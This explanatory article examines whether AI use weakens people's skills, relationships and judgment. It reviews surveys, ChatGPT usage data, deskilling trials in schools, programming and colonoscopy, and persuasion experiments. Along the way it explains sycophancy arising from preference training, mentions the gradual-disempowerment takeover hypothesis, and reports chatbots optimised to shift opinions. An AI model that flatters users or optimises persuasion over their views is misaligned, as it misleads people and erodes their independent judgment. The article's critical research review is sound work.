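# Could AI gradually take over human thinking, relationships and daily decisions? The arguments and the evidence

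## What the claim says and what would support it

Chatbots are computer programs that answer written or spoken messages in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI released the best known, ChatGPT, to the public as an experiment in November 2022. People now use chatbots to draft letters, look up symptoms, talk through a quarrel or find company when they are lonely, and newer versions can also book and buy things for their users. These habits have given rise to a popular claim that AI will end up taking over everything, including what people think, whom they love and what they decide each day.

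People mean different things by this, and evidence for the mildest meaning does little for the strongest. The claim breaks down into three, each stronger than the one before:

1. Wide use: many people turn to AI systems for thinking, company and decisions.
2. Weakening: this use leaves them with poorer abilities, thinner ties to other people or worse judgment than they would otherwise have had.
3. Irreversible loss: the weakening spreads through society, and people can no longer undo it.

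The third claim is related to a hypothesis that researchers call gradual disempowerment. In this hypothesis, which 80,000 Hours summarises in *Gradual disempowerment*, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without AI suddenly seizing power.

### One person, three claims

Delegation means letting an AI system do a piece of thinking, choosing or acting that a person would otherwise do themselves. A man who lets a chatbot write every message he sends to his partner is delegating. He is one more case of wide use, but this alone does not show weakening, which would mean that after a year he writes or listens worse than he would have without the chatbot, or that the couple has grown apart because of it. He may have written badly for years and learned from the drafts how to apologise, or he and his partner may talk every evening and use messages only for errands.

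Suppose he has lost the skill. This would be deskilling, which means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a tool does the work. He can still stop and relearn, though some of his messages will be clumsy at first. His partner can object or leave, and his friends may never take up the habit. The loss becomes irreversible only if so many people write this way that anyone who stops is at a disadvantage, or if too few people are left who could teach the skill.

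The news site News Anyway retells a real case of this sort. Lindsey Hall, a writer in Texas, began to suspect that the man she was seeing used AI to write to her, because his answer to a question about their relationship seemed cold and formal. About five months in, she found a conversation in which he had told ChatGPT that he was not proud of her. They broke up soon afterwards. The conversation proves that he confided in a chatbot, but the chatbot may not have spoiled the relationship. He may have held that opinion of her anyway, and Hall was free to leave. The same article describes a man who used ChatGPT after a disagreement with his wife to work out how they might have misread each other. He says earlier therapy is the reason he asked for insight rather than vindication.

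It also quotes Rachel Wood, a cyberpsychology researcher, who expects the skills of listening and compromise to "atrophy" and believes that AI is changing the foundations of relationships across society. She may be right, but within a few sentences she moves from people using AI to their skills weakening to society changing, and the article cites no study that tracked anyone's listening skills over time.

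### What a chatbot is and how preference training shapes it

A chatbot runs on a large language model. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a function that takes in a string of words and returns a probability for every word that could come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word.) The program picks a likely word, adds it to the string, and repeats until the answer is complete. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the probabilities.

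Developers commonly set these weights in two stages. In pre-training, they train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The model can then continue many kinds of text, but it has no particular tendency to give helpful answers. Given a question, it might produce five more questions, as on an exam paper. Developers add that tendency in post-training by showing the model examples of good answers, rewarding it for answers that an automatic check can confirm as correct, and training it to avoid harmful ones.

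Post-training also usually includes preference training, which adjusts a model to give answers that human raters or users approve of. In a common version, raters see two answers to the same message and pick the better one. The developers train a second model to predict these picks by giving each answer a score. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), which is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A leads by one point. The chatbot then produces many answers, the second model scores them, and the developers adjust the chatbot's weights to make the kinds of answers that scored well more likely.

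This procedure optimises for raters' approval at the moment of reading. Developers can check a sum or a piece of code against the right result, but they have no such check for a message to a partner or for advice on whether to leave one, so they have to use the raters' approval as a proxy for quality. If raters like to hear that they were in the right, the training will favour answers that say so. Researchers call the resulting habit sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes the answer less accurate or the advice worse.

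### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys provide evidence about how widely AI is used. A survey of a representative sample can establish how many people report using a chatbot and for what. Their answers depend on their memory and candour, and on the wording of the question. For example, someone embarrassed about having an AI girlfriend may not mention it.

Conversation logs avoid that problem because they record what people actually typed, but they don't capture what happens outside the conversation. A log may contain forty messages the AI drafted for a user to send to a partner, without showing how the partner reacted or whether the user could have written them alone.

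To learn about weakening, researchers have to compare people, and the easiest comparison is between users and non-users. Selection effects can distort it. These are differences between the two groups that existed before the use and are easy to mistake for its result. Loneliness is the standard example. Imagine 1,000 adults, of whom 200 are lonely. Suppose that 30% of the lonely ones take up a chatbot for company, against 5% of the rest, and that the chatbot changes nobody's mood. There are then 100 users, 60 of them lonely, and 900 non-users, 140 of them lonely. A survey would find loneliness in 60% of users and about 16% of non-users, and a careless reporter would blame the chatbot. Now suppose that the chatbot actually cured 20 of the lonely users. The survey would still find loneliness in 40% of users and about 16% of non-users, and the reporter would still conclude that the chatbot makes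 people lonely.

These figures are invented, but real users do differ from other people. In a survey of 2,028 UK adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), those who had sought company or emotional support from AI were younger than the rest, a difference that chatting cannot have caused. For *Large Language Lovers* (2026), researchers interviewed 13 people in relationships with AI. Six described past trauma, such as the loss of a loved one, and six felt that the AI met emotional needs that their social circles did not. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common such experiences are, but they illustrate how distress can come before chatbot use. Statisticians can adjust for differences such as age, but only if the study measured them.

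A randomised trial avoids selection bias by letting chance decide who gets the chatbot. The groups then start out alike on average, even in respects that nobody measured, so a difference at the end that is too large to be luck comes from the assignment. What that difference tells us depends on what the researchers gave the other group, since a chatbot may do worse than a talk with a friend and better than an evening alone. Trials are also usually short, and chatbots keep changing. According to Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT had run on models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 by the autumn of 2025, with smaller updates in between, so a result may describe a version that nobody can use any more.

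Long follow-ups, which measure the same people over months or years, can show whether the use or the trouble came first, and whether an effect fades once people stop. They don't rule out selection unless people were also randomly assigned to use the chatbot or not. A divorce, for example, can both make a person lonelier and lead him to start using a chatbot in the same month. People also drop out of these studies, often the ones who fared worst or lost interest. To measure deskilling, researchers need to test how well people perform without the tool at the end of the study and compare them with people who never had it. Dependence means that a person functions worse or is distressed when the AI system is unavailable, so researchers have to see what happens when it is taken away.

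Irreversible loss is harder to test than either. A trial compares individuals within a society that otherwise stays the same, and nobody can assign whole countries to have chatbots or go without them. Support for this claim has to come from arguments about how the loss would spread, checked by looking for signs that people who want to cut back cannot.

### How many people use chatbots, and for what

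There is good evidence that chatbots are widely used, at least in the United States. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and 49% reported using chatbots. 24% of adults used them daily, including 4% who used them almost constantly. The share of users was 33% in 2024, but Pew has since changed the wording of its question, so the size of the rise is approximate. News Anyway mistakenly extends the series back to 18% in 2023. That was Pew's figure for ChatGPT alone, and the matching figure for 2026 is 44%.

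The other half of adults do not use chatbots, and roughly seven in ten of them think they are unlikely to start within a year, according to the full report on the survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Six in ten non-users named lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots. Some non-users still read AI-generated text, however. Sixty per cent of adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so at least one adult in ten reads these summaries without using a chatbot.

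OpenAI reports more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users worldwide and more than 100 million paying customers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which covers the company's 2 December press briefing. The weekly figure was about 700 million in July 2025. These are OpenAI's own counts, and they include a person with two accounts twice. Google claims a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, but monthly figures shouldn't be compared with weekly ones, as TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out.

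Pew also asked what people use chatbots for:

| Purpose | Share of US adults, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% |
| Tasks at work (employed adults only) | 38% |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 24% |
| Medical advice | 20% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% |
| News | 13% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Companionship | 4% |

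Chatterji and colleagues still provide the most detailed breakdown of actual conversations. Six of the seven authors list OpenAI as an affiliation. They sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, took one message from each, and had a language model sort the messages by topic so that no researcher read them. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, made up about 29% of messages. By the end of the period, writing and looking for information each made up about 24%. Messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% to 73% of the total within a year.

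The team also sorted messages by what the user wanted. In 49% of them the user asked for information or advice, in 40% the user wanted ChatGPT to produce something, and in the remaining 11% the user expressed a view or feeling without asking for anything. The first group is the closest measure in these data of help with decisions, but it is a loose one because it includes factual questions, such as who was president after Lincoln, as well as requests for help choosing a health plan.

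Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%. Chatterji and colleagues contrast this with a ranking by Zao-Sanders, also from 2025, that put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI. Zao-Sanders gathered his cases from Reddit, Quora and online articles, and people are more likely to post about falling in love with a chatbot than about using one to translate an email.

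The low figure may still understate intimate uses of chatbots. The man who has ChatGPT write to his partner would probably not be counted, because the scheme puts personal communication in a separate category, under writing. The sample excludes users who gave their age as under 18, conversations that users had deleted, and everyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training. Intimate talk may well be more common in those excluded conversations. The sample also contains no companion apps. Even 1.9% comes to about 50 million messages a day at the volume of June 2025, when users sent some 2.6 billion daily.

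Pew's 10% for emotional support is compatible with the 1.9% because Pew counted people, while Chatterji and colleagues counted messages. Someone who asks for recipes every day and for comfort once a month counts toward Pew's 10%, but few of their messages count toward the 1.9%. Among chatbot users alone, Pew's figure is about one in five.

Newer data suggest slow growth from this low base. In the ChatGPT logs analysed for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants treated the program as a companion less often than as an assistant or adviser, but the companion role grew gradually over the period. These breakdowns provide little evidence about AI agents, which take actions as well as answer. OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots and introduced in September 2026, act without waiting for a message that a researcher could classify.

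## Handing over thinking and the loss of skill

People often hand work such as writing a draft or a piece of code to a chatbot, which saves effort but can also take away practice. Suppose a student pastes a word problem into a chatbot. She gets the answer without turning the words into an equation, which is what her teacher wanted her to practise. If she does this all year, she may never learn how. Her father, who could once solve such problems and now leaves them to a chatbot, may slowly forget.

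Both cases are deskilling, but the father's is harder to prove, because researchers also need to know how good he was before. Most experiments so far have been on learners.

The process can reinforce itself, because a person who has practised less finds the next task harder and has more reason to delegate it. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes this among software engineering students. When they got stuck, some of them turned to AI for more help instead of repairing their own understanding. One student who could not work out what was wrong alone got a concise explanation from a new model. Another used AI for unfamiliar parts of a project, such as the database, and it changed so much at once that the student could not tell whether it was on the right track. These recollections illustrate the cycle, but they can't show how common it is.

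In the survey for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers said that with AI they spent less time searching documentation, stepping through code to see what it does, and discussing problems with colleagues. They reported finding bugs and solving hard problems on their own about as often as before. If they are right, they still practise solving hard problems but do less of the reading and talking from which programmers learn. They may be wrong, since someone who watches an AI system fix a bug may later remember fixing it themselves.

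Deskilling can take three forms. People may do worse work when the tool is gone, miss more of the tool's mistakes, or give up sooner when working alone. One can happen without the others. For example, someone may still be able to add fractions but no longer bother to.

### Learners without the tool

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested what happens when pupils practise mathematics with a chatbot and then lose access to it. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, they ran the trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions. One group practised with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, another with a tutoring version that gave hints but held back the answer, and a third without AI.

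KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on the test that followed. Pupils with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice sheets would have thought that both chatbots were helping a great deal. Pupils who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, even the high achievers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where two of the researchers work.

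The tutoring version removed the harm, which supports the optimistic view that the damage depends on how a chatbot answers and that developers can avoid it. However, pupils learned no more from it than from working alone. The trial tested only one tutor, built on a 2023 model, over four sessions, so it can't settle whether a better one would raise learning. A tutor might also do more for a child who has nobody else to ask.

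Data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, show signs of the same problem over a longer period. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems, which a student can copy into a chatbot within seconds, with graph problems, which require reading and moving a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems, as would be expected if they had begun to use chatbots. The fall was 27% among college students, 31% among high-school students and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5, where children have less freedom to use AI. In supervised placement tests, the gap between the two kinds of problem did not change, which suggests that the fall was not just due to students becoming faster at word problems.

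The researchers then looked at 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised tests. Over the same eleven quarters, the odds of getting a word problem right (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have had a 70% chance of answering correctly would have about a 64% chance. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a fall in the odds of between 2% and 44%.

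This was an observational study, and the researchers inferred AI use from the pattern of times and answers. Four of the five authors work at McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS. The researchers argue that only AI use fits the results, because the odds of a right answer to a word problem rose by 85% on unsupervised tests. But a decline in students' reading could also explain the results, since it would have hurt performance on word problems more than on graphs, and cheating could have hidden this on unsupervised tests. The supervised answers also begin in mid-2020, so all those from before ChatGPT come from the pandemic years. I would not put much weight on the exact size of the decline, but its direction agrees with the Turkish trial.

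### Programmers learning a new library

Adults learning at work face a similar trade-off. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

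Programmers with the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. (Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably made them better at finding errors.

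Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
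| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked the assistant to explain things scored about as well as those without it, or better. But these programmers chose their own way of working, so their scores don't prove that asking for explanations prevents the loss of skill. The seven who asked only about concepts may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with, and the best score in the table comes from only two people.

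The setting may also have made the loss larger than it would be in a job. Everyone was paid a flat $150 and told to finish as fast as possible, so they had little reason to study a library they might never see again. But the assistant could only chat, and Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn even less with a coding agent, which can write and change code with fewer questions from the user. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports higher productivity but poorer understanding with agents.

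### Experienced doctors after AI arrives

None of this shows that people lose a skill they already have. The main evidence of such loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The team compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.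 With the software running, the share was 25.3%, which is below the rate before it arrived, although that difference could be due to chance.

If the fall is real, it also complicates the case for the software. In randomised trials, doctors find more adenomas with the software than without it, but Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that some of that advantage comes from doctors doing worse when it is off.

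There are several reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole fall:

- Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. The centres used the free capacity for patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 in about the same length of time. The doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients.
- The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand fell the most. This is what tends to happen after an unusually good few months, even when nothing has changed.
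- Five women accounted for most of the fall. Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the fourteen men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change well within chance.
- The number of advanced adenomas per examination, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same. These are rare, however, so the study could easily have missed a change.

I also doubt that "deskilling" is the right word. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors are unlikely to have changed for reasons unrelated to AI, because the skills of such experienced people are unlikely to change much in so short a time. By the same reasoning, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. Romańczyk, one of the lead researchers, called the results a surprise and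 blamed them partly on overreliance, according to Fortune (2025). A lapse of attention should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, though a missed adenoma is just as harmful to the patient in either case.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the effect. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it, and found only this study.

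The software does seem to help while it is on. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at facilities for US military veterans, 42 with a detection device and 97 without. Doctors with the device found more adenomas, whatever their skill level. A hospital that never has to switch the device off may accept some loss of unaided skill in return, as long as someone there can still tell when it misses adenomas.

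### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people also stop trying. In their first experiment, US adults recruited online worked through fraction problems. Some had a GPT-5-based assistant in a sidebar that already had every solution, so they could get an answer by typing "answer?". After twelve problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers. The assistant group solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% in the control group.

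These figures probably overstate the harm from AI. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to leave out people who could not do fractions at all. But people in the AI group who could not do fractions could still pass by using the assistant. This rule and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which probably left the AI group with more people who were weak at fractions.

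The team noticed this and ran a second experiment with 667 people, using a short test beforehand to decide whom to exclude. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Once the comparison was fair, the AI group's loss of performance was about a third as large as in the first experiment, and there was only weak evidence that its members gave up more often.

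The effect was stronger among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They skipped 13% of the final problems and solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group. The answer-seekers and hint-seekers had similar scores on the test beforehand, but that test had only three easy problems, and people who ask for the answer may care less about the task.

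The whole session took about 15 minutes. Someone who loses a helper halfway through a paid survey may skip a fraction problem because she is annoyed, and still persist with her tax return the next day. The trial with programmers may be another sign that people are reluctant to work without AI. In an early version, 35% of those assigned to work without it used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin then warned people explicitly, and about 25% still did. But I would not call this dependence, because these were online workers on a flat fee, who had a good reason to save effort.

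Liu and colleagues say that small samples limit some earlier research, including the programmers' trial and *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), an essay-writing study by Kosmyna and colleagues that recorded brain activity by EEG, with electrodes on the scalp. Even with a larger sample, lower brain activity while a chatbot does the writing would not show that the writer had lost any ability, because delegation alone would be expected to lower it.

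### Missing the tool's mistakes

People who delegate their thinking to AI can still protect themselves if they notice when its answer is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people notice, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

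In the first of their three experiments, 359 people solved seven such puzzles in a laboratory. Two-thirds could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each time with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time.

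| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 80% figure overstates the harm, because many of the people who accepted the chatbot's wrong answers would have made the same mistakes alone. Those answers were the ones people tend to come up with anyway, and people without a chatbot failed on more than half of the puzzles. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure.

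Even when the chatbot was right only half of the time, access to it slightly raised the average score, to about 51%. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. I am more worried that people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, against 65 for those without it, and did not become significantly less confident when it gave them more wrong answers.

People can catch more of a chatbot's mistakes when they get rewards and feedback. In the third experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The experiment can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the feedback. In ordinary life, a person who takes bad advice from a chatbot may not find out it was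 bad for months, if ever.

These participants had not lost any skill, so the experiments show that people failed to check the answers but provide little evidence about whether they could have. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed the wrong answers less often, which is one sign that ability matters. If being able to solve a problem helps someone catch a wrong solution, then losing that ability will also make them worse at checking.

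People often start checking an answer because they admit they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) finds that AI advice makes people less willing to admit this, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy. The chatbot in the experiment was designed to be wrong almost every time. Nobody has yet tested whether the effect is as strong with a chatbot that is usually right, which is the more common situation.

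### Why this may differ from calculators and satellite navigation

An obvious objection is that calculators spared people long division and satellite navigation spared them map reading, and few would want to give up either. Shaw and Nave treat both as harmless "offloading", in which a person hands a limited task to a tool and keeps thinking. They don't draw the line consistently, though, because in the same paper they also give following Google Maps through unfamiliar streets as an example of people letting machines reason for them.

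I think the more useful difference is how much of the problem the person still has to understand. A shopper with a calculator must know to multiply the price by the number of items. With a chatbot, she can photograph the shelf and ask what her items will cost, without deciding what to calculate. The students who paste in whole word problems are also leaving that decision to the chatbot, and they will need to make it themselves when a problem comes without instructions.

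The risk of losing a skill also depends on how easily people can notice errors without it. A driver whose navigation system picks the wrong street finds out when he arrives, even if he can't read a map. He depends on the system and may be helpless without a signal, but he can judge the result. A shopper can catch a mistyped price if she has a rough idea of the total, so estimating is worth keeping even if people no longer do long division. A mistake in a contract or a medical opinion may go unnoticed until it does harm, and the person most likely to catch it earlier is someone who could have done the work.

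Shen and Tamkin make a similar distinction between programming skills. They left writing code out of their quiz, partly because a programmer can easily correct syntax errors with a web search or an AI system. They tested whether people could read code and find errors in it, since someone has to check what AI systems write. By this standard, losing the ability to tell why a program fails matters much more than forgetting where a bracket goes, because a programmer without that ability can't supervise the tool. The wide gap on the error-finding questions is therefore the most worrying result of their trial.

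Not everyone needs to keep every skill. Most passengers can't fly a plane and rely on pilots and inspectors. Programmers can check code with automatic tests, and a second AI system can check the first, though the two systems may share blind spots. Some people also gain abilities through AI. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it, which left them with the skills they had before. Relying on others to check the work becomes fragile when beginners stop doing the tasks that would teach them to check it.

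### What nobody has measured yet

The trials are short. The fractions task took a quarter of an hour, the programming session just over an hour at most, and the mathematics lessons six hours in all. The colonoscopy study covers six months. The ALEKS data span years but compare successive groups of students rather than following the same ones. Liu and colleagues do cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates still performed worse some time after AI-assisted coursework. None of the studies here randomly assigned people to use AI or not and then followed them for several years.

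Without such follow-ups, we cannot tell whether small losses add up or level off. A programmer who learns little from one session with an assistant may learn the rest over the next month, when something breaks. It is also unclear how quickly a skill returns when people start practising again, and therefore whether the loss is irreversible. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for a period with AI and a period without. These would help if the periods were long enough for a skill to fade and recover.

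Researchers have also paid little attention to what people do with the time AI saves them. A student who finishes her word problems a third faster may watch videos or study chemistry. A fair account would include any chemistry she learned, but the tests in these studies cover only the task that AI took over. They would also miss a change that affects everyone at once, such as people's language and ideas becoming more alike.

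Long trials will be hard to run because it is difficult to keep a comparison group away from AI for even an hour, let alone for years. Researchers will also have to wait until 2029 to test people who had ChatGPT throughout secondary school, because children who were eleven when it came out will turn eighteen that year.

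## How well AI changes people's minds

A chatbot usually gives reasons along with its answers, and those reasons can change what the user believes. A campaign, company or government could exploit this by instructing a chatbot to argue for its side. Researchers have tested how much such chatbots can change people's views on subjects from immigration to chemtrails. In these tests the chatbot pushes everyone towards a fixed position, whereas a sycophantic chatbot shifts towards what the user already thinks.

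### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose a woman reads the statement "Cities should ban petrol cars from their centres" and rates her agreement at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. She is then randomly assigned to spend ten minutes with a chatbot that either argues for the ban or chats about something unrelated. Afterwards she rates the statement again. If the people who heard the arguments average 58 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 8 percentage points.

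Researchers need the control group because people rarely give the same answer twice, and some keep thinking about the question on their own. A control group can't show whether people raised their rating just to please the researchers. A follow-up months later helps, since few people would still remember which answer seemed welcome. It also shows how much of the effect lasts.

An effect of 8 points is an average change in people's ratings, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone may have moved by 8 points, or one person in ten by 80. Someone who moves from 15 to 23 still opposes the ban, while someone who moves from 46 to 54 now supports it.

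To estimate the effect on a whole country, we also have to multiply by the share of people who have the conversation. If one adult in twenty has it, an effect of 8 points moves the national average by 0.4 points, which could still decide a close referendum.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compared 19 language models on 707 political issues, using almost 77,000 responses from UK adults in three experiments. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the control group had no persuasive conversation. The average version of the chatbot moved people's views by 9.4 points. One month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

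A conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than a 200-word message it had written. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one on controversial issues in the United States.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the post-training. If so, developers could make their models considerably more persuasive without making them bigger, perhaps without intending to.

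Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used about 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would shift the reader's opinion most. The chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This is similar to preference training, but the score predicts a change of opinion instead of a rater's approval. The method raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of GPT-4o in August 2024. In the large commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points.

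The team concludes that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. That is plausible, but the small model's result also depended on a version of GPT-4o, which scored the replies.

The choice of strategy mattered too. The researchers gave the chatbots one of eight sets of instructions, the simplest of which was just to be as persuasive as possible. Chatbots with that instruction moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Some techniques that psychologists recommend did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, or recasting an argument in terms of the listener's own values.

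Chatbots that made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. Differences in the number of these claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions tested. This correlation alone doesn't show that making more claims caused the greater persuasion, because versions that made more claims may also have differed in other ways.

### Tailoring arguments to a person

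Many people worry that a chatbot could use what it knows about someone to find the argument that will persuade them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested this in short debates with 900 people. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another person, arguing an assigned side of a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

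When GPT-4 had personal information about participants, the odds that they ended up closer to their opponent's view were 81% higher than in debates between two people without such information. The data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from 26% to 161%. GPT-4 had no clear advantage over a human when it lacked personal information.

The paper also reports that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 won over 64% of people. In a simpler analysis, participants moved 0.36 points further on a five-point scale when they debated GPT-4 with personal information than when they debated another person. This difference is partly due to GPT-4 avoiding a backlash, because people in all the other kinds of debate tended to harden towards the side they had to argue for. The researchers measured opinions right after the debate,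 so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it, but that result came from a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.07) and that this comparison can't show whether the information helped.

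Larger experiments suggest that personalising messages helps only a little. Hackenburg and colleagues tried several kinds of personalisation, including training on people's attitudes, their reasons and nine personal details. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailored messages.

A chatbot that someone has confided in for a year knows much more about them than these details. It may know that their father lost his job when a factory closed. These experiments provide little evidence about how persuasive a chatbot could be if it used that kind of knowledge.

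### Chatbots against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. UK participants discussed one of ten policies in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

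The competitive debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation.

| Persuader | Number | Shift compared with control group |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
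| Competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI models | 6 | about 13 points |

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. When the researchers estimated the effect of each debater and online worker separately, none did better than the AI average.

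During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the gain could have been due to chance.

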